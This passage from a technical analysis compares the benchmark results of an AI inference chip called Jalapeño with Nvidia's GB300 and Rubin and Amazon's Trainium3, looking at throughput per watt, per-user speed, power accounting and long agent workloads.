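These ratios imply that multi-token prediction cut the GB300's time per request by about 40%, from 5.99 seconds to about 3.6, but raised its peak throughput by only about 11%, from 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt to about 13,100. The small throughput gain is to be expected, since most of the tokens belong to prompts and multi-token prediction does not speed up prefill.

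OpenAI expects multi-token prediction to make Jalapeño three to five times faster at the same energy per token. With it, the GB300's shortest request became about 1.65 times faster. The two measures differ, but the comparison is a reason not to multiply Jalapeño's speeds by three or five until the gain has been measured.

### Where 54 and 104 come from

The 54-fold and 104-fold figures come from the rival's fastest setting, which uses almost no batching. Shan and colleagues say the GB200's data point on GPT-OSS is from a run that served one user at a time.

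The DeepSeek figures imply the same. A 9,000-token request that takes six seconds averages 1,500 tokens per second. At the GB300's 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, each user needs nearly 13 kilowatts of rated power, or about nine GB300 packages. The real requests were slightly shorter than 9,000 tokens, so the test probably ran one user on a group of eight packages. At the same speed per user, Jalapeño serves about eight users per kilowatt.

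A ratio like this depends almost entirely on the speed at which it is measured. On Kimi, Jalapeño's advantage is 1.5 times when each system runs at its peak. Shan and colleagues report an advantage of more than nine times at 100 tokens per second per user, and OpenAI reports 56 times at 182. At 183 the ratio would be infinite, because the single-token GB300 can't run that fast. Ibarra and colleagues warn about the same effect in Nvidia's favour. In their data, Rubin's lead over the GB300 jumps to 5.4 times at 300 tokens per second per user only because the GB300 has reached its "last, barely viable point".

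The 104-fold figure is a poor guide to what an operator would gain in practice. An operator who needed 169 tokens per second from a GB300 would turn on multi-token prediction, which would put that speed well within the GB300's range.

On DeepSeek, Jalapeño keeps 62 per cent of its peak throughput at 169 tokens per second per user. It keeps 37 per cent on Kimi at 182 tokens per second and 27 per cent on GPT-OSS at 535. An operator can therefore give users quick responses without running the machine nearly empty. Jalapeño's own throughput also drops steeply near its top speed. If its fastest DeepSeek run served one user on eight chips, throughput was about 5 per cent of the peak. If that run used 32 chips, it was about 1 per cent.

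### Throughput per package

Multiplying each peak by the package's rated power removes the power comparison:

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per package | Rival | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | Jalapeño by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | GB300 by 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | GB300 by 30% |

The GB300 leads Jalapeño in peak throughput per package, but Jalapeño answers a single user about four times as fast, so TechRadar overstates the result when it calls the GB300 much more powerful in all the tests. TechRadar puts the GB300's lead at 20 to 25 per cent, which is right for DeepSeek without multi-token prediction but too low for Kimi. With multi-token prediction, the lead on DeepSeek grows to about a third.

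A GB300 package contains two large compute dies, and Jalapeño has one. On DeepSeek, Jalapeño leads by 1.7 times per die, the same as its lead per rated watt, because the GB300 has twice the dies and twice the rated power. Jalapeño therefore has the same advantage for a buyer limited by the supply of advanced silicon as for one limited by power, but the GB300 leads per package, which matters to a buyer who pays by the package.

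### Which power to divide by

Jalapeño's measured maximum of 550 watts is 21 per cent below its rated power. Using the measured figure instead of the rating would raise its performance-per-watt lead over the GB300 on DeepSeek from 1.7 to 2.1 times, but only if the GB300 drew its full rated 1,400 watts. OpenAI published no measurement of the GB300's power draw. If the GB300 also stayed 21 per cent below its rating, the lead would remain 1.7 times. The two chips would tie on measured power only if the GB300 drew about 660 watts at peak throughput, which is unlikely for such a heavily loaded chip.

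Whole-system power for Jalapeño is about 160 kilowatts per pair of racks, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Lenovo lists a GB300 rack, including its host processors, at 135 kilowatts with peaks of up to 155, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists it at up to 140. Excluding the peaks, both figures work out to about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. The rest of the system therefore adds nearly 80 per cent to the rated power of the Jalapeño package, compared with only about a third for the GB300.

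| Peak throughput divided by | Jalapeño's ratio to GB300, DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packages | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Rated package power | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 550 W for Jalapeño, 1,400 W for GB300 | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Expected system power, 160 kW and 135 kW | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Power to reserve, 180 kW and 155 kW | 1.28 | 1.17 |

The last two rows matter most to an operator short of electricity, and in them Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput falls to between 15 and 28 per cent. On DeepSeek, its lead over the GB300 with multi-token prediction is only about 12 per cent when measured by expected system power. OpenAI's choice of rated package power therefore makes its chip look better, even though that measure doesn't account for Jalapeño running below its rating.

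Shan and colleagues also used whole-system power for their headline chart, and gave the other chips multi-token prediction. They found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in "almost all scenarios", which is consistent with the narrow margins at peak throughput. At high speeds per user, the choice of divisor hardly matters, because a 25 per cent change is small next to a ninefold lead. The latency figures need no divisor, so they are the most solid part of OpenAI's results.

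### Rubin

TechRadar and TNW both objected that OpenAI had not tested Jalapeño against Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which Shan and colleagues also consider the fairer comparison.

As of August, the only public Rubin results on the same kind of test came from CoreWeave, a cloud company. In July it measured DeepSeek R1 on a Rubin rack and reported ten times the GB200's throughput per megawatt at the same speed. Ibarra and colleagues found that the tenfold figure depended on GB200 results from 2025. Compared with the GB300's performance in July 2026, Rubin had about twice the throughput per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times at 200.

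Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's results with CoreWeave's Rubin results and concluded that Jalapeño delivers more answer tokens per megawatt, even though Rubin used multi-token prediction and Jalapeño did not. They found the two almost equal on cost. Rubin costs an estimated $3.57 per GPU-hour to run, compared with $2.36 for the GB300.

This is encouraging for OpenAI, but the evidence for Rubin is limited. CoreWeave's numbers came from a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. Jalapeño's lead may also disappear at the largest batches. If Rubin delivers about twice the GB300's throughput per megawatt there, and Jalapeño only 1.1 to 1.3 times, Rubin is ahead by at least 50%. This estimate combines two separate comparisons whose peaks may occur at different speeds, but it suggests that Jalapeño beats Rubin mainly at medium and high speeds per user.

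Nvidia has since reported much larger gains for Rubin. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, published the day before OpenAI's results, reports up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on coding agents. Nvidia says it measured this at a single speed, 160 tokens per second per user, and that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The figure is open to the same doubt as OpenAI's 104. In November, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt for agents on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. If Rubin improves on Blackwell more with agents than with short requests, the July comparison understates the performance Jalapeño has to beat.

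### Long sessions and newer models

A single request of 8,000 tokens is a poor model of how people now use AI. NVIDIA reports that SemiAnalysis has put the test that uses such requests into "maintenance mode". Its successor, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of a coding agent, including the pauses while tools run and the bursts of requests from sub-agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra built it from 393 of their own company's sessions (*AgentX*, 2026). In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 prompt tokens and 413 answer tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 prompt tokens.

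Agents can reuse the KV cache for most of each prompt, so speed depends on whether that cache is still in memory and whether the next request reaches the chips that hold it. A short, isolated request doesn't test either condition. As of August, Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño.

Results on other hardware show that the objection is serious. According to Quilici and colleagues, AMD made great progress over six months in running the 8,000-token test across several servers. On AgentX, the same approach improved results only slightly at high throughput and made them worse at low latency.

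They also tested a divided memory like Jalapeño's by running MiniMax M3 on GB200s with the KV cache split into four private parts. When a session's next request went to the wrong part, the system had to recompute up to 300,000 tokens. It found only 29 per cent of the reusable tokens in its cache, when 96 per cent was possible, and throughput was 40 per cent lower than with an ordinary arrangement. Jalapeño's memory is split into 64 parts per chip. A core can read parts other than its own over the on-chip network, but OpenAI's software has more placement decisions to get right.

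Jalapeño's hardware looks well suited to long sessions, because chips with high memory bandwidth handle large caches better. Memory capacity also matters. Quilici and colleagues found that a server of eight B300s running 384 sessions could serve 91 per cent of reusable tokens from fast memory. The B200, which has less memory, served only 73 per cent, even with about half as many sessions. Jalapeño has less memory per package than the B300 but about 60 per cent more per rated watt.

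Jalapeño's host memory may be slightly too small for storing caches. When fast memory is full, a system can keep old caches in the host's ordinary memory. Quilici and colleagues find this most effective when the host has 1.5 to 3 times as much space for caches as the fast memory does. Eight Jalapeños have 1.86 terabytes of fast memory. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights were stored at 4 bits each, they would take up 0.8 terabytes, leaving about 1.06 terabytes for caches. The host tray's 1.5 terabytes would be about 1.4 times that, just below the recommended range.

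The models were also old. Ibarra and colleagues describe DeepSeek R1 as no longer widely used, and tease AMD for still quoting GPT-OSS 120B in the summer of 2026, a criticism that applies equally to OpenAI. But new models were hard for everyone to run. In its first week, Kimi K3 was unusable on AMD's chips for realistic workloads with standard software, and the B200 also ran it badly at first. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.49 terabytes, which is too much for one B200 server but would fit on one tray of Jalapeños, with about 370 gigabytes left for caches. Only a test can show whether the kernels would run fast.

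Other custom chips have moved on to AgentX, the harder test. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, write that Google's TPUv7 first appeared on InferenceX in September with single-turn results, and that customers then asked for AgentX. In late November, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, reported AgentX results for Amazon's Trainium3. Across the whole range of speeds, it produced tokens more cheaply than every accelerator in the comparison except Vera Rubin.

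SemiAnalysis now lists Jalapeño among the chips InferenceX covers, and OpenAI's engine, Teacup, among the software. This does not mean Jalapeño has run AgentX, because InferenceX still includes the older tests and has AgentX data for only some combinations.

### Memory, process, software or design

Newer-generation memory, a newer manufacturing process, and software written for these models on this chip could each explain Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell, apart from its architecture. The published results allow us to roughly separate the effects of these factors from those of the architecture.

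HBM4 explains very little of Jalapeño's lead in single-user speed. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, or 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Eight GB300s can read that in 0.29 milliseconds, and eight Jalapeños in 0.15. The time between tokens was 5.90 milliseconds on the GB300s and 1.43 on the Jalapeños, so even infinitely fast memory would have saved the GB300s only 0.29 of the 4.47-millisecond difference. Jalapeño runs at 1.70 gigahertz, slightly slower than Nvidia's chips usually run, so the newer process did not provide a faster clock either.

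The chips spend the remaining time on everything except reading weights. If both runs used eight chips, this time was about 92 microseconds per layer on the GB300 and 21 on Jalapeño. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to remove this kind of delay, so the latency results support its view that GPUs spend most of their time waiting.

The benchmark runs are weaker evidence for the design's remedy, because software can remove some of the same delays. On B200s, the single-kernel program TileRT made another large model run about three times as fast for one user. If a GB300 gained as much on DeepSeek R1, it would reach about 500 tokens per second, compared with Jalapeño's 700. The hardware would then account for a factor of 1.4 in Jalapeño's 4.1-fold speed advantage. TileRT's gain may not carry over to another model and precision, but OpenAI's gigakernel uses the same single-kernel approach, and the August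 comparison was against GPUs running conventional software.

The middle of the curve is better evidence for the architecture, because TileRT serves only one request at a time, whereas Jalapeño stays fast while serving many users. On Kimi, Jalapeño led by a factor of more than nine at 100 tokens per second per user. It has 3.9 times the GB300's memory bandwidth per rated watt, or 2.9 times per watt of system power. Bandwidth could therefore explain a factor of three or four, which would leave a factor of two or three for the shorter waits and the software combined.

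At peak throughput there is no sign that the architecture helps. Running DeepSeek at 13,700 tokens per second, each Jalapeño performs about 1.0 PFLOP/s, ignoring attention, which is 8 per cent of its peak 4-bit rate. The GB300 performs about 1.2 PFLOP/s, also 8 per cent of its peak. Jalapeño's lead of 1.7 times in throughput per watt is close to its advantage of 1.8 times in peak arithmetic per rated watt. The newer process and the choice to run each package at lower power are enough to explain that lead.

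Jalapeño also uses its memory bandwidth less efficiently than the GB300 in these runs. It processes about 890 tokens per second for every terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with about 2,060 on the GB300. OpenAI aimed to get more out of existing bandwidth, and it has done so at high speeds per user, where Jalapeño processes about 560 tokens per second per terabyte per second and the GB300 about 20, but not with large batches. Part of the shortfall may be temporary, since OpenAI was still improving both the software and the silicon in August.

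Rubin is the best available control for Jalapeño's hardware because both chips use HBM4 and a 3-nanometre process, but Rubin keeps a GPU's memory system. If Jalapeño still leads Rubin at medium speeds once both have mature software, neither HBM4 nor the manufacturing process can explain the lead. So far, the results reflect differences in both hardware and software, and Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's lead to faster software development rather than to inferior Nvidia hardware.

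Chen and colleagues found that Amazon's Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even for small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot. Jalapeño's designers set out to solve the same bandwidth problem, but Amazon solved it with the older HBM3E memory, and with scratchpads and copy engines instead of Jalapeño's caches and prefetching.
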